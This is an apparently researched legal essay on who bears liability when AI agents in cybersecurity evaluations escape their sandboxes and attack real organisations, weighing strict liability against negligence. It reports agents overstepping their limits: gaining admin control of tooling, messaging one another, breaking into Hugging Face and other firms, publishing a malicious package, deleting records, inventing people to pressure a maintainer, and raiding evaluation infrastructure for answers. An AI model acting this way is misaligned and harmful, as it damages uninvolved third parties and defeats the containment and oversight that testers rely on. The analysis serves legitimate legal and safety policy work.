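# Legal Responsibility for Harms Caused by AI Agents During Research Evaluations

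## The 2026 test incidents and the legal terms needed to judge them

An AI agent is a system built on an AI model that chooses and carries out its own steps towards an assigned goal, using tools such as a web browser or a command line. Developers or outside evaluators test agents in research evaluations, often before release, to learn what the model can do or tends to do. Some of these tests measure hacking ability. The testers give the agent a practice target to break into, usually inside a sealed-off set of computers called a sandbox, and see how far it gets.

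In 2026 OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google each disclosed that agents in tests of this kind had broken into the computers of real organisations. Lawyers call these organisations third parties because they did not build the model, run the test or use the agent, and had no contract covering the test. They still had to clean up, and it is unsettled who should pay for that. Courts have rules on dangerous activities, careless conduct, organisations that act through others, and defective products, but these rules are older than AI agents and do not all lead to the same answer.

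### OpenAI and Hugging Face

The best-documented case is the July 2026 intrusion into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a set of 898 exercises in finding and exploiting security flaws. For the test, it had switched off some of the safeguards used in its public products to measure everything the models could do. The agents had no direct internet connection, but they could fetch software packages through an internal tool.

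In its technical report on the incident, OpenAI acknowledges that there were signs of trouble with that tool well before July. In late May an internal team saw agents using it to leave messages for one another, and also saw instances of internet access that OpenAI had not allowed. On 27 June a security alert led responders to an ExploitGym run, and the staff on call advised that there was no need to stop it. Then:

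- 5 July: The tool had crashed the night before, and responders found that agents had gained administrator control of it. Staff took it offline and, over that day and the next, closed the weaknesses they knew about.
- 7 July: Staff resumed the cyber evaluations.
- 8 to 10 July: Agents got out of the test environment, reached the internet and began looking on Hugging Face for material about their exercises.
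- 11 to 13 July: Agents broke into Hugging Face's production systems, the live computers that run its service.
- 16 July: Hugging Face announced the intrusion and said that it had reported it to law enforcement. It did not know who was behind it.
- 17 July: OpenAI, which was a Hugging Face customer, got in touch to ask whether the breach had affected its own data.
- 19 and 20 July: A new alert led OpenAI to investigate, and within a day it connected its own agents to the intrusion, told Hugging Face and blocked ExploitGym from running.
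- 21 July: OpenAI disclosed its part publicly.
- 26 August: OpenAI published its technical report. On the same day researchers from METR, which evaluates AI models, and Redwood Research, an AI safety group, published a separate one.

By OpenAI's count, the agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and downloaded four private code repositories. They also collected passwords and keys to other company systems, including internal messaging, and copied some private data onto public pages. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the company rebuilt the compromised machines, replaced the stolen credentials and brought in outside forensic specialists. It found no tampering with the public models and datasets that its users rely on.

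In an update to its first announcement, OpenAI (2026) said that the agents had got into four accounts on four online services besides Hugging Face. They used one account as a relay and another for storage, and only read the contents of the other two.

Most of this account comes from OpenAI, the company a victim would sue. The outside check on it is useful but narrow. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, report that about 1,200 agents found the shared message board and about 700 of them joined the attack. The three investigators spent a total of six days at OpenAI, unpaid, with access to more than a thousand unredacted transcripts. But OpenAI could redact non-public information from what they published, and they did not examine how it had handled the incident or check the claims in its own report. The account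 of the decisions of 27 June and 7 July, which would matter most to a court, therefore depends on OpenAI's own statements.

The two reports also differ slightly on the agents' goal. OpenAI said in July that they were trying to get solutions to the exercises, whereas Wijk and colleagues concluded that they were mainly trying to learn how the automated scorer worked. Neither found any sign that a person had directed the attack. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) includes an excerpt of one agent's reasoning that attacking Hugging Face was "arguably unauthorized", which the agent then weighed against its goal. Whether such reasoning can ever count as somebody's intent is a hard question, and it matters for any claim or criminal charge that depends on intent. The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* quotes Hugging Face's chief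 executive, Clément Delangue, as strongly believing that there was "no malicious intent" on OpenAI's part.

### Anthropic, Meta, Google and the UK institute

Prompted by OpenAI's announcement, Anthropic began reviewing 141,006 of its test runs on 23 July and stopped all its cyber evaluations the same day. By the next day it had found three intrusions, which it made public on 30 July in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). In August, staff found a fourth, from January, while gathering transcripts for METR. In September Anthropic published *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, which covers all four.

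The four tests had much the same set-up. The prompt told the model that it was in a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left the test environment connected to the internet. The same outside partner built all of them, and in July Anthropic identified it as Irregular, a security firm that evaluates AI models.

The models used the open connection in different ways. In one test, the fictional target shared its name with a real company, and Claude Opus 4.7 attacked the real company in four separate runs. It took credentials and reached a database holding several hundred rows of live data. According to Anthropic's September account, the model also downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records. In another test, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, the public repository from which most Python software is installed. The package was available for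 less than an hour, but 15 real systems installed and ran it. One belonged to a security company, and the model used that company's leaked credentials to get into its database.

An unreleased research model broke into a third company's application and stopped once it identified the target as real. Stopping may have been luck, because the model kept attacking in most of the re-runs that Anthropic started from various points in the episode. In the January case, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into third-party systems after being unable to abort its task.

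In July, Anthropic thought the incidents were closer to an operational failure than a model failure, because the models had been misinformed about where they were. By September it had concluded that the models had disregarded considerable evidence that the internet was real, and it called their conduct reckless. In law, recklessness is the state of mind of a person who knowingly takes an unjustified risk. Anthropic used the term to describe a pattern in a model's behaviour, so the word should not be read as an admission about its staff.

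Meta confirmed its own case on 5 August. Its Muse Spark 1.1 model had got into another company's internal environment and, as Cyber Daily reported, made several changes there. Meta's spokesperson blamed "a misconfiguration by Irregular" in a statement quoted in *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing* (Willison, 2026). Irregular agreed that it was the same test-environment fault that Anthropic had already disclosed.

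Google's case dates from May but became public only in September, when The Wall Street Journal reported it and Google confirmed it. Irregular also ran that test. A Google security executive said that the Gemini model had entered three outside websites it took to be within the scope of the test (The Straits Times, *Gemini hacked 3 companies in first known breakout by Google’s AI*, 2026). The model reportedly retrieved no information from them (Kerns, *Gemini hacked multiple companies in cybersecurity test gone awry*, 2026).

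The *Incident Report* from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models from several developers, covers a single exercise of 122 runs. Between 25 and 28 July, agents in 10 of those runs took 19 actions against real people and organisations. Mythos 5 took 17 of the actions and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two. In the worst sequence, an agent tried to slip malicious code into an open-source project and invented several people to press the maintainer into accepting it. The maintainer refused. AISI had given the agents internet access on purpose, so none of them had to escape from anything. It has found no resulting real-world harm.

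| Tester | Victim | Taken or damaged | How it came to light |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI (July) | Hugging Face; accounts on four other services | Private code, credentials, some private data; servers that needed rebuilding | Hugging Face detected it; OpenAI made the link a week after the intrusion ended |
| Anthropic with Irregular (Opus 4.7) | A company with the same name as the fictional target | Credentials and user data; deleted records | Anthropic's July review |
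| Anthropic with Irregular (Mythos 5) | A security company; 14 other systems that ran the package | Credentials, access to a database | Anthropic's July review |
| Anthropic with Irregular (research model) | One company | Access to an application and its credentials | Anthropic's July review |
| Anthropic and the same partner (early Opus 4.6, January) | Third parties that Anthropic has not named | Unauthorised access | Anthropic's August search |
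| Meta with Irregular | One company, not named | Changes to internal systems | Meta confirmed it to reporters on 5 August |
| Google with Irregular (May) | Three companies | Access; reportedly no data | Press report in September, then confirmation by Google |
| AISI (25 to 28 July) | An open-source project, its maintainer and other GitHub users | No real-world harm found | AISI's own security monitoring |

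The agents in these cases reached the outside world in different ways. OpenAI's agents defeated a barrier that OpenAI had put up. In the tests involving Irregular, the barrier was missing by mistake, and at AISI the testers had deliberately left it out. Whether any of these arrangements was careless is a question of negligence law, and the answer could easily differ among them. In a letter written after Meta's disclosure, the Office of Senator Blunt Rochester (2026) called "misconfigurations" with testing partners unacceptable when the stakes are this high.

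Hugging Face is the only victim known to have detected the intrusion on its own. Anthropic had reached two of its first three victims by the end of July, and neither had noticed anything. Without Anthropic's disclosure, they might never have known they had a claim.

### Who could be responsible

Four kinds of party recur in these cases. The developer built the model. The evaluator designed or ran the test, and may be the developer itself (OpenAI), a contractor (Irregular) or a public body (AISI). A host owns the computers or online service on which the test runs, or through which the agent acts once it is outside the test environment. PyPI and GitHub are hosts, as is Modal, a cloud company on whose servers OpenAI's agents took over a customer's application. The victim is whoever suffers the loss.

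One organisation can fill two of these roles. Hugging Face was the main victim in July and also a host, since the agents stored what they had taken on its public pages. Some cases also involve another company. OpenAI's agents broke out through an internal tool that was made by the software firm JFrog and had flaws that nobody had yet discovered.

The agent is not on this list because nobody can sue or prosecute it. It owns nothing, and the law in the United States, the United Kingdom and the European Union does not treat it as a person. Any legal responsibility must fall on a human being or an organisation.

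### Civil and criminal liability

The victim brings a civil case, usually for money, and has to show that its claim is more likely true than not. The state brings a criminal case, which can lead to a fine or prison, and has to prove guilt beyond reasonable doubt. Most serious crimes also require intent, knowledge or recklessness, which can be hard to prove when no person chose the target or knew that an attack was under way.

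Hugging Face's report to law enforcement is a matter of criminal law. The Decoder notes that the company had already contacted the FBI by the time OpenAI realised its own models were responsible. After OpenAI came forward, it was unclear whether Hugging Face would withdraw the complaint. That choice would not settle the matter in the United States, where prosecutors decide whether to bring charges, though they may well lose interest if the victim does. A prosecution would also be an unreliable way to get compensation, because criminal courts can order an offender to compensate a victim only after a conviction. A victim who mainly wants its costs back will normally look to civil law, particularly tort law.

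### The parts of a tort claim

A tort is a civil wrong, other than a breach of contract, for which a court can order compensation. The most common tort is negligence, and a claimant must prove four things to win. Hugging Face is a convenient example.

The first is duty, meaning that the defendant was legally obliged to take care towards people in the claimant's position. Courts do not recognise this duty towards everyone for every kind of harm, so Hugging Face would need to show that OpenAI owed it to outside companies whose systems its agents might reach.

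Breach is the failure to take reasonable care. A court compares what the defendant did with what a reasonable organisation would have done, given what the defendant knew or should have known at the time. Here the argument would centre on the alert of 27 June and the decision to resume testing on 7 July.

Causation involves two questions. The first is factual, and concerns whether the harm would have happened anyway. If OpenAI had kept its evaluations switched off after 5 July, the intrusion of 11 to 13 July would almost certainly not have happened. The second is whether the connection is close enough to hold the defendant responsible fairly, which courts usually decide by considering whether harm of that general kind was foreseeable. OpenAI could point out that a long chain of choices by the agents lay between its decision and the damage. Hugging Face could reply that the test was meant to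 find out whether agents would make such choices.

Damages, finally, are the losses for which a court will award money. AISI's agents behaved about as badly as any in the table, but if nobody suffered a loss, nobody has much of a negligence claim. Even a real loss may not qualify, because courts are reluctant to compensate pure economic loss, which is financial loss that does not follow from injury to the claimant's person or property. Much of the cost of cleaning up after an intrusion may be pure economic loss.

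### Four candidate rules

Under strict liability for abnormally dangerous activities, the tester pays for the kind of harm that makes the activity dangerous, even if it was careful, much as a company that blasts rock does. Under negligence, the tester pays only if its failure to take reasonable care caused the harm. Under enterprise liability, an organisation bears the losses typical of its activity, because it profits from the activity and is well placed to prevent, insure against or spread them. Under product liability, a business that sells or distributes a defective product pays for the harm the defect causes.

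In practice, these rules differ mainly in what the victim must prove. Under strict liability, the victim must still prove causation and damages but not breach, which in an AI case avoids a long and expensive fight over internal logs that only the developer holds. Under product liability, the victim must prove that a product was defective rather than that the developer was careless, and the rule applies only if there was a product.

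### How a test differs from ordinary use

Most discussion of liability for AI agents starts with a customer who buys access to an agent and gives it an instruction. The agent then harms an outsider while carrying out the instruction, which makes the customer an obvious person to sue. The contract between customer and developer will often settle which of them bears the cost, and the developer can argue that the customer misused its product.

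When an agent causes harm in a test, no customer has bought it. The model that did most of the damage at Hugging Face was an internal research prototype that OpenAI never intended to release. No user gave the order either. The developer or its evaluator wrote the task, told the agent to attack something and switched off safeguards that a member of the public would have met. That makes it much harder to shift the blame to anybody outside the test, though the developer and evaluator can still dispute responsibility between themselves. There is also normally no contract with the victim that deals with the risk. OpenAI's customer relationship with Hugging Face is unusual, but nothing OpenAI has published suggests that it covered attacks by OpenAI's agents.

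The other difference is purpose. OpenAI runs ExploitGym to find out what a model can do and to design suitable safeguards before release. Anthropic and AISI give much the same reason for their tests. If developers stopped testing for fear of being sued, dangerous abilities would be discovered later and in worse places. A court or legislature might therefore reasonably go easier on a tester than on a company that cut corners to ship a product. But a developer runs such a test because it suspects the model may be able to break into real systems, so it will find it difficult to argue afterwards that an intrusion was unforeseeable.

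## Strict liability: the case from hazardous-activity law

Strict liability would appeal to a company in Hugging Face's position because the company would not have to prove that OpenAI's decisions of 27 June and 7 July were careless. Courts impose it for only a few activities, such as blasting, and American courts in recent decades have been reluctant to add new ones.

### From a flooded mine to six factors

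In the 1860s two English mill owners, John Rylands and Jehu Horrocks, had a reservoir built to supply their mill, over old mine shafts loosely filled with soil and rubbish. When the reservoir filled, water broke through the shafts and flooded the mine that Thomas Fletcher was working nearby. The owners did not know about the shafts. Their engineer and contractor had noticed them and had not taken proper care, but Fletcher sued the owners and won. In *Rylands v Fletcher* (1868), decided by the House of Lords, Lord Cairns adopted the lower court's rule that a person who brings something onto his land that could do damage if it escapes "must keep it in at his peril". Lord Cranworth added that such a person is responsible "however careful he may have been".

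Cairns confined the rule to "non-natural use" of land, which roughly means bringing something onto it that would not otherwise be there. If water had drained naturally through the mill owners' ground into the mine, Fletcher would have had no claim. The owners could also have escaped liability by showing that the flood was Fletcher's own fault or, perhaps, an act of God.

A sandboxed evaluation resembles the facts of Rylands v Fletcher. The developer brings a hacking agent onto its computers for its own purposes, and outsiders are safe only while the agent stays there. Rylands and Horrocks had to pay even though their contractors were the careless ones. Anthropic and Meta were in roughly that position when test environments that Irregular had built turned out to be connected to the internet.

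English judges have since narrowed the rule considerably. In *Read v J Lyons and Co Ltd* (1946), a shell exploded in a munitions factory, killing one man and injuring a government inspector. The inspector did not allege negligence but argued that a company making high-explosive shells should be strictly liable to people on its premises as well as to people outside. The House of Lords rejected the claim because the rule requires the dangerous thing to escape from a place the defendant occupies or controls to a place outside, and nothing had left the factory. In 2003 the same court refused to apply *Rylands* to a council whose leaking water pipe had washed away the ground under a gas main, since an ordinary water pipe is neither especially dangerous nor unusual. Australia's highest court had by then abolished the rule and left such claims to negligence.

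A British victim of an AI test would therefore get little from *Rylands*. English courts treat the rule as protecting people with an interest in land, and an agent that copies passwords doesn't interfere with anyone's land. This would be an obstacle even if a generous judge found an escape because the intrusion crossed from the tester's computers into someone else's.

American courts took up the idea and loosened its tie to land. The American Law Institute, a private body of judges, lawyers and academics, publishes Restatements, which are summaries of the case law that do not bind courts but often persuade them. Under the first Restatement of Torts (1938), an activity was "ultrahazardous" if it necessarily carried a risk of serious harm that even the utmost care could not eliminate, and if it was not a matter of common usage. The Restatement (Second) changed the term to "abnormally dangerous"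 and, in section 520, replaced the definition with six factors for a judge to weigh. Sykes (2007), in *Strict Liability versus Negligence in Indiana Harbor*, reprints them. In plain words they are:

- Is there a high risk of some harm to people, land or belongings?
- If harm happens, is it likely to be great?
- Would the risk remain even if people took reasonable care?
- Is the activity unusual, or do many people do it?
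- Is it out of place where it is going on?
- Do its dangers outweigh its value to the community?

In *Indiana Harbor Belt R. Co. v. American Cyanamid Co.* (1990), Judge Richard Posner of the Seventh Circuit, the federal appeals court in Chicago, used an 1822 case about a hot-air balloon to illustrate the factors courts weigh when deciding whether to impose strict liability. The balloonist came down in a New York vegetable garden and had to pay for the vegetables that the crowd trampled when it rushed to help him. He had not been careless, because at that time nobody could steer a balloon to a chosen spot. But the risk of harm was high, and the balloon might have landed on the crowd. Few people went ballooning, a dense city was the wrong place for it, and its value as recreation was not enough to offset the danger.

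Posner thought a judge should first ask whether care could have prevented the accident. If so, negligence law is enough. If not, strict liability gives the defendant a reason to move the activity, change it or do less of it.

The American Law Institute simplified the test again in section 20 of the Restatement (Third), published in 2010. An activity is abnormally dangerous if it is not in common usage and creates a foreseeable and highly significant risk of physical harm even when everyone involved takes reasonable care. Location and value to the community are no longer separate factors. "Everyone involved" includes the potential victims, so a tester could argue that a company with decent security would have kept the agent out. The limit to physical harm is a serious obstacle for victims who lost mostly data and staff time. State courts can choose either version, and many still use the six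 factors.

### Two rocket tests

The closest case-law analogy to an AI evaluation is a company testing a prototype. Two American courts have ruled on such tests, both involving rocket motors.

In 1958 Reaction Motors began testing an engine for the X-15, an experimental supersonic aircraft, under contracts with the United States government. Its test stands were about 3,500 and 6,800 feet from the centre of Lake Telemark, a village in New Jersey. Residents complained that the noise was unbearable and that their walls and foundations were cracking. The company met them and hired consultants on ground vibration and sound, who said that the tests could not have caused the damage. For some months it ran its main tests only between 7 a.m. and 8 p.m., but it extended its hours after the Air Force pressed for faster progress. Eleven married couples and four other residents sued.

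The trial judge threw out the neighbours' negligence claims but let the jury consider whether the tests were a nuisance, meaning an unreasonable interference with the use of their homes. The jury awarded $25,605, the estimated cost of repairs, and $75,000 in punitive damages. In *Berg v. Reaction Motors Division* (1962), the Supreme Court of New Jersey upheld the repair costs and struck out the punitive award. The court was willing to assume that the company had taken great care and that its tests were of great public value. Those points might have defeated a request to stop the tests, but the neighbours were asking for money. The court said that an ultrahazardous activity "should pay its own way" when it does damage. It thought this applied with even more force to rocket tests than to blasting, partly because the company had carried on after repeated complaints.

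In 1962 Lockheed Propulsion damaged a neighboring ranch's well with a single test of what was reputedly the largest solid-fuel rocket motor yet fired. Lockheed had acquired about 9,100 acres in a California valley, bordering the 160-acre ranch on three sides. It had also tried to buy the ranch, and its lawyer had told the owners, "We have to have your land before we can test." When the owners asked Lockheed to call off the firing, it refused and promised to cover any damage. The motor burned for 132 seconds, and eighty minutes later the ranch's well water turned muddy. The well's casing had sheared 95 feet down, and a replacement well never produced reliable drinking water. An appraiser valued the ranch at $206,000 with a working well and $60,000 without one.

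In *Smith v. Lockheed Propulsion Co* (1967), the trial judge ended the case before it reached the jury, partly because he saw no evidence of negligence. The California Court of Appeal agreed that there was none, because ordinary people do not know how a careful company tests a rocket and no witness had told the jury what good engineering practice required. But the owners suing Lockheed had offered an expert on this, and the trial judge had wrongly refused to hear him, so they got another chance to prove negligence. The appeal court also held that the rocket test was ultrahazardous, citing the size of the motor and the rarity of such firings, and sent the case back for trial. It treated Lockheed's land purchases as evidence that the company knew a risk would remain however careful it was.

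Much of this applies to AI. Jurors know no more about sandbox design than about test stands. A developer's precautions could also count against it, as Lockheed's land did, because an elaborate enclosure suggests that the developer considered the system dangerous. This result is uncomfortable because the precautions are sensible.

Both rocket companies also argued that they should share the government's immunity because they were working under government contracts. The New Jersey judges found nothing to show that the government had chosen the site or dictated how to run the tests. The California judges refused immunity even assuming that Lockheed had followed its contract exactly. An AI evaluator working for a public body could not count on that defence either. The California Court of Appeal also assumed that the federal statute permitting tort suits against the United States does not cover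 liability without fault, so strict liability would probably not apply to a test that a federal agency ran itself.

Both rocket tests went as planned, and they harmed the neighbours because a large motor shakes the ground and the air even when it works properly. Most of the 2026 intrusions are importantly different because something had gone wrong first, which makes them look more like the railway yard accident that Posner considered.

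### A leak that care would have prevented

In January 1979 the chemical company American Cyanamid loaded 20,000 gallons of acrylonitrile, which is flammable and highly toxic, into a leased railway tank car in Louisiana. A week later, at a switching yard near Chicago, workers saw the chemical gushing from an outlet with a broken lid. About 3,000 people had to leave the area for a few hours. Illinois environmental officials ordered the railway that ran the yard to decontaminate the site. The work cost the railway $981,022.75, and it sued Cyanamid to get the money back.

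The railway won at first. In *Indiana Harbor Belt R. Co. v. American Cyanamid Co.* (1987), Judge Moran of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Illinois ruled that shipping the chemical in bulk through a residential area was abnormally dangerous. He thought reasonable care could not completely remove the risk of a spill. He took "common usage" to mean how many people take part in an activity, not how often it happens, so daily shipments by a handful of companies did not make the shipping common. He considered an activity out of place wherever an accident would do much more harm than elsewhere.

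Posner and his colleagues reversed that ruling. The leak "was caused by carelessness", he wrote, whether by Cyanamid, one of the railways or the owner of the tank car. The chemical had not eaten through the tank. He reasoned that the danger of a spill is negligible if a tank car is properly maintained, and that negligence law is enough to ensure this maintenance. He distinguished a Washington State case in which a petrol tanker had exploded and destroyed any evidence of what went wrong. He also doubted that hazardous chemicals could be routed around cities, because the main junctions of the American railway network are in cities. And he insisted that abnormal danger is a property of activities, not substances, so the question was whether shipping acrylonitrile was abnormally dangerous.

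Sykes, who has taught the case for years, thinks the outcome was sensible but the reasoning questionable. In his view, the court would have had a better basis for dismissing the claim if it had held that the railway accepted the risk, since moving freight was its business and it was part of the chain of contracts for moving the chemical. That argument would not help a developer against the victim of a test. Hugging Face was not taking part in ExploitGym, and no contract had exposed it to the agents. But judges tend to follow Posner's reasoning, under which a victim seeking strict liability must address the possibility that better precautions would have prevented the harm.

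### Why some lawyers think AI qualifies

Gabriel Weil, a law professor, was arguing for strict liability well before the 2026 incidents. In *Your AI Breaks It?*, he compares developing the most advanced AI systems to blasting or keeping a tiger. His main reason is that nobody yet knows how to make these systems reliably safe, so a developer can follow every accepted practice and still produce something dangerous. He quotes a 2024 letter to California lawmakers in which Anthropic described best practices in AI safety as "the subject of original scientific research". If that is right, a court that asks only whether the developer followed best practice will not hold it liable in the cases that matter most. One of his examples is a model that can materially help with a major cyberattack despite state-of-the-art safeguards.

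Weil would make developers pay in such cases, and would add punitive damages where a small accident suggests that a much larger one could have happened. He does not think existing law clearly does this, and told Filan in the interview *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil* that tort law would need "some tweaks". He also said that where several companies have handled a model, a court would have to work out which of them did something abnormally dangerous, and that a judge rather than a jury would decide whether the activity qualified.

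The American legal scholar Renee Henson also argues that AI poses a serious risk even with reasonable care, and so counts as an abnormally dangerous activity.

Weil is mostly concerned with training and deploying models, and testing does not fit neatly into either category. He wants developers to hold a model back until they have good evidence that it is safe, and testing is one of the main ways to get that evidence.

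*Advanced AI Is Ultrahazardous. Let's Treat It That Way* (Porcaro, 2026), published eight days after OpenAI's disclosure, applied the doctrine directly to testing. Keith Porcaro, who teaches at Duke Law School, notes that developers themselves say their models are getting better at exploiting security flaws, including flaws in the sandbox, and that safeguards on a system this complex are bound to be imperfect. He concludes that nobody can fully remove the risk to other people's computers, just as some risk of flying debris remains with dynamite. He adds that under strict liability, judges and juries would not have to decipher cutting-edge research to decide what a reasonable developer would have done, the difficulty that defeated the ranch owners' negligence claim against Lockheed. He suggests that the company hosting a model and the party using it might be jointly liable for harm from testing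 or using it.

Porcaro admits that the argument isn't certain to succeed, because courts have traditionally applied strict liability to injuries and property damage, not to financial loss and stolen data. He thinks judges might extend it to those harms, or that state legislatures could do so by statute.

His example could also help the other side. He calls the OpenAI case perfect because the company tested an advanced model with few safeguards and took nearly a week to realise that it was responsible for the breach. Those facts would fit a negligence claim just as well. They suggest that more safeguards and better monitoring might have helped, and if so, Posner would say that no stricter rule is needed.

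Some critics also object that judges have kept strict liability for dangers that everybody already recognised, such as dynamite. The case against AI used to rest largely on forecasts, so this objection was stronger in 2024 than it is now, at least for hacking tests. People still disagree about whether AI could cause a catastrophe, but nobody disputes that agents under test have broken into outside companies, because the companies that ran the tests have said so.

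### The factors applied to a hacking test

Suppose a developer runs an evaluation like ExploitGym, giving an unreleased model a series of hacking exercises with its safeguards off, on computers with some route to the internet.

The likelihood of harm depends on how one counts. Anthropic's July review found three incidents in 141,006 runs, a low rate, but that total presumably includes many runs in which the agent had no way to leave the test environment. At AISI, where agents were deliberately given internet access, 10 of 122 runs (about one in twelve) included actions against real people or organisations. Developers also run these tests in huge numbers, so even a tiny chance per run can produce several intrusions a year. A defendant would ask the judge to consider the risk of a single run, while a victim would point to the whole testing programme. The victim probably has the stronger argument,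 since five testing organisations have disclosed incidents in a single year.

The harm has been modest so far. But Posner counted the harm the balloon could have done when it landed, and a judge who did the same here would have reason to worry. Mythos 5's malicious package reached real systems in less than an hour, and OpenAI's agents ran code on the servers of a company whose models and datasets other developers build on. If the agents had tampered with those files, the damage could have spread to many users.

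Whether the activity counts as common usage depends on how the parties describe it. Using AI is now about as ordinary as driving, which is Posner's example of something too common for strict liability. But only a few developers, contractors and public institutes test whether a model with its safeguards off can break into computers. Posner's point that strict liability applies to activities rather than substances helps the victim here, who doesn't have to show that AI models are abnormally dangerous in general. The developer would answer that security firms have been breaking into their clients' systems, with permission, for decades, and that this is the same work with a new tool. That is a fair point about the exercises themselves, but human testers do not usually go on to attack third parties.

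The meaning of "place" is less obvious for a computer test. Lockheed argued that its valley was remote, and the California Court of Appeal accepted that blasting in truly isolated country might not attract strict liability, but the ranch next door meant that Lockheed's site was not isolated. An agent connected to the internet is not isolated either, because it can reach a company on another continent as easily as one across the street. On Judge Moran's reading, a machine with a route to the internet is the wrong place for this work if an isolated machine would do.

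Value to the community is the developer's best factor, since the public gains when testers find dangerous abilities before release. Such testing has far more public value than a recreational balloon flight. But in *Berg* the Supreme Court of New Jersey treated public value as a reason to let an activity continue, not as a reason to leave the neighbours uncompensated. A court that followed the Restatement (Third) would not weigh public value as a separate factor.

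A victim would do reasonably well on these five factors. The outcome would probably depend on the sixth, whether the risk remains even with reasonable care.

### Disconnected tests and agents that get out

A tester could remove most of the danger by running the exercises on computers with no connection to the outside world. It could load the software packages beforehand, so the agents would not need the tool through which OpenAI's agents got out. The model may have to run on other machines, but the link to them does not have to lead to the internet. None of the intrusions that developers disclosed in 2026 began in an environment with no route out. It is therefore hard to say that the risk was unavoidable in the way that a balloon's landing place was in 1822.

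This argument can backfire on a developer that uses it. If a reasonable tester would have disconnected the computers, a developer that left a route open is liable for negligence even without strict liability. If disconnecting them goes beyond reasonable care, perhaps because it makes the tests too slow or unrealistic to be useful, then a risk remains after reasonable care, and the victim has satisfied the factor that Posner put first. The 1938 wording would have helped the developer, since "the utmost care" presumably includes disconnecting the computers, but Section 520 refers only to reasonable care.

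A victim could also argue that disconnecting a test moves it somewhere safer, like taking the balloon out of the city, rather than running it more carefully. One of Posner's own reasons for having strict liability was that it encourages defendants to move their activities.

Strict liability is harder for victims to establish in the tests where a link was left open by mistake. The mistake resembles the broken lid on the tank car in *Indiana Harbor*, because a routine check would presumably have found it. A judge who follows that case would treat the mistake as ordinary carelessness and require the victim to prove it.

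Supporters of strict liability can reply that an AI agent, unlike acrylonitrile, can search for weaknesses in its containment. OpenAI's responders closed the weaknesses they knew about, and within days the agents got out through others that nobody had yet discovered. Porcaro cites a report from AISI that a model facing an impossible benchmark had tried to break into the institute's evaluation infrastructure to find the answers. Precautions that seem adequate to their designers may not be adequate against a system skilled at finding what they missed. Because developers run these tests to learn how far that skill has grown, they will often be wrong about whether the containment is strong enough.

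The reply also has some force for misconfigured tests. Anthropic later reported that its models had ignored signs that the internet was real, so the open connection was only part of the cause. The harm also required the agent to attack someone, and checking the network settings does not reduce an agent's tendency to attack.

Still, the incidents show that particular enclosures failed, but they don't show that reasonable care fails in general. OpenAI had warnings in May and June, and a judge might well think that a careful company would have stopped or isolated the tests then. Without those warnings, the July intrusion would be quite close to the balloon case, because the barrier looked sound and the agent found an unknown flaw in it. As agents improve, more accidents may be of that kind, which would strengthen the argument for strict liability.

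AISI's July exercise is closer to the rocket tests. The institute had deliberately left the internet connection open, so there was no barrier to fail, and the agents' actions against real people resulted from the test running as designed. The exercise would be a good case for strict liability if AISI were subject to American law and anyone had suffered a loss.

### What courts are likely to do

In Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI*, Ryan Calo, a law professor at the University of Washington, predicts that judges who see AI as socially useful will probably stay with negligence rather than hold its makers strictly liable under current law.

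For AI in general he is probably right. AI is in common use, most people regard it as useful, and, as Sykes notes, modern American courts have resisted expanding strict liability in other fields. The condition about social usefulness carries less weight than it seems to, because the judges in *Berg* took the value of the X-15 tests for granted and still made the company pay. But a judge who thinks an activity valuable can avoid the doctrine in many ways, and the easiest, as in *Indiana Harbor*, is to find that somebody could have been more careful.

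A claim limited to hacking tests would be more likely to succeed. The California Court of Appeal ruled on an unusually large motor in a valley with a neighbour, not on rockets in general, and a judge could be just as specific about an unreleased model with its safeguards off and a route to the internet. OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google are all headquartered in California, so a victim may be able to rely on the state's own rocket case. The victim would have to persuade the judge that stolen credentials and weeks of staff time are comparable to a sheared well casing, and that the developer could not have prevented the accident by taking ordinary care. A victim who failed on either point would have to show, as Calo expects most claimants will, that the developer was negligent in its testing, release, monitoring or safeguards, and the industry has few settled norms for judging that.

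## Negligence: the case for asking whether the test was run carefully

In *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Ketan Ramakrishnan of Yale Law School says he thinks negligence should be the main liability rule for AI developers, not just a fallback for victims who cannot get strict liability. He points out that negligence is the only kind of tort liability that clearly applies to developers under existing American law. It also covers a wide range of conduct, including how a developer stores a model, lends it to a tester or runs it internally, even if the developer has sold nothing.

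Ramakrishnan prefers negligence to strict liability mainly because a developer that has to pay for every harm, while other people enjoy much of the benefit of its work, will do less of that work than the public would want. Weil would make developers pay for all the harm and subsidise the useful work separately. Ramakrishnan doubts that any legislature could run such a subsidy, because a general-purpose model has too many uses. That is a good objection for a chatbot that gives medical advice, the sort of example he uses. It is weaker for safety tests, because a government can pay for a defined test, as the UK already does through AISI.

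In *The Law of AI Is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions* (2024), Ian Ayres and Jack Balkin, also of Yale, treat AI programs as agents that create risks for other people but have no intentions. A court should therefore look at whether the people who designed and used the program took reasonable care. Ramakrishnan thinks that an agent pursuing goals can have intentions in the sense the law needs, but he agrees that courts should judge the developer's conduct and not the agent's. On either view, a court would not have to decide what OpenAI's agents meant to do at Hugging Face, and would look instead at what OpenAI's staff did, what they knew and what else they could have done.

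### The duty to outsiders

Duty is the easiest of the four elements to establish when the harm is physical. Van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung explain in *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* (2024) that a company owes reasonable care to everyone whose person or property its activities foreseeably put at risk, even without a contract. They think a company could be liable under existing law if, for example, its researchers test a model by prompting it to write a computer worm, and the worm gets through a weakness in the containment, spreads to millions of machines and damages property. This example is close to the 2026 cases.

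In *United States v. Stevens* (2008), which Ramakrishnan cites, the Supreme Court of Florida recognised a laboratory's duty to guard anthrax against theft by someone who might use it to kill. The court rejected an argument similar to one a developer might make, that it cannot owe a duty for wrongdoing it neither ordered nor wanted. The case of an agent that breaks out of a test by itself seems simpler, because there is no thief to share the blame.

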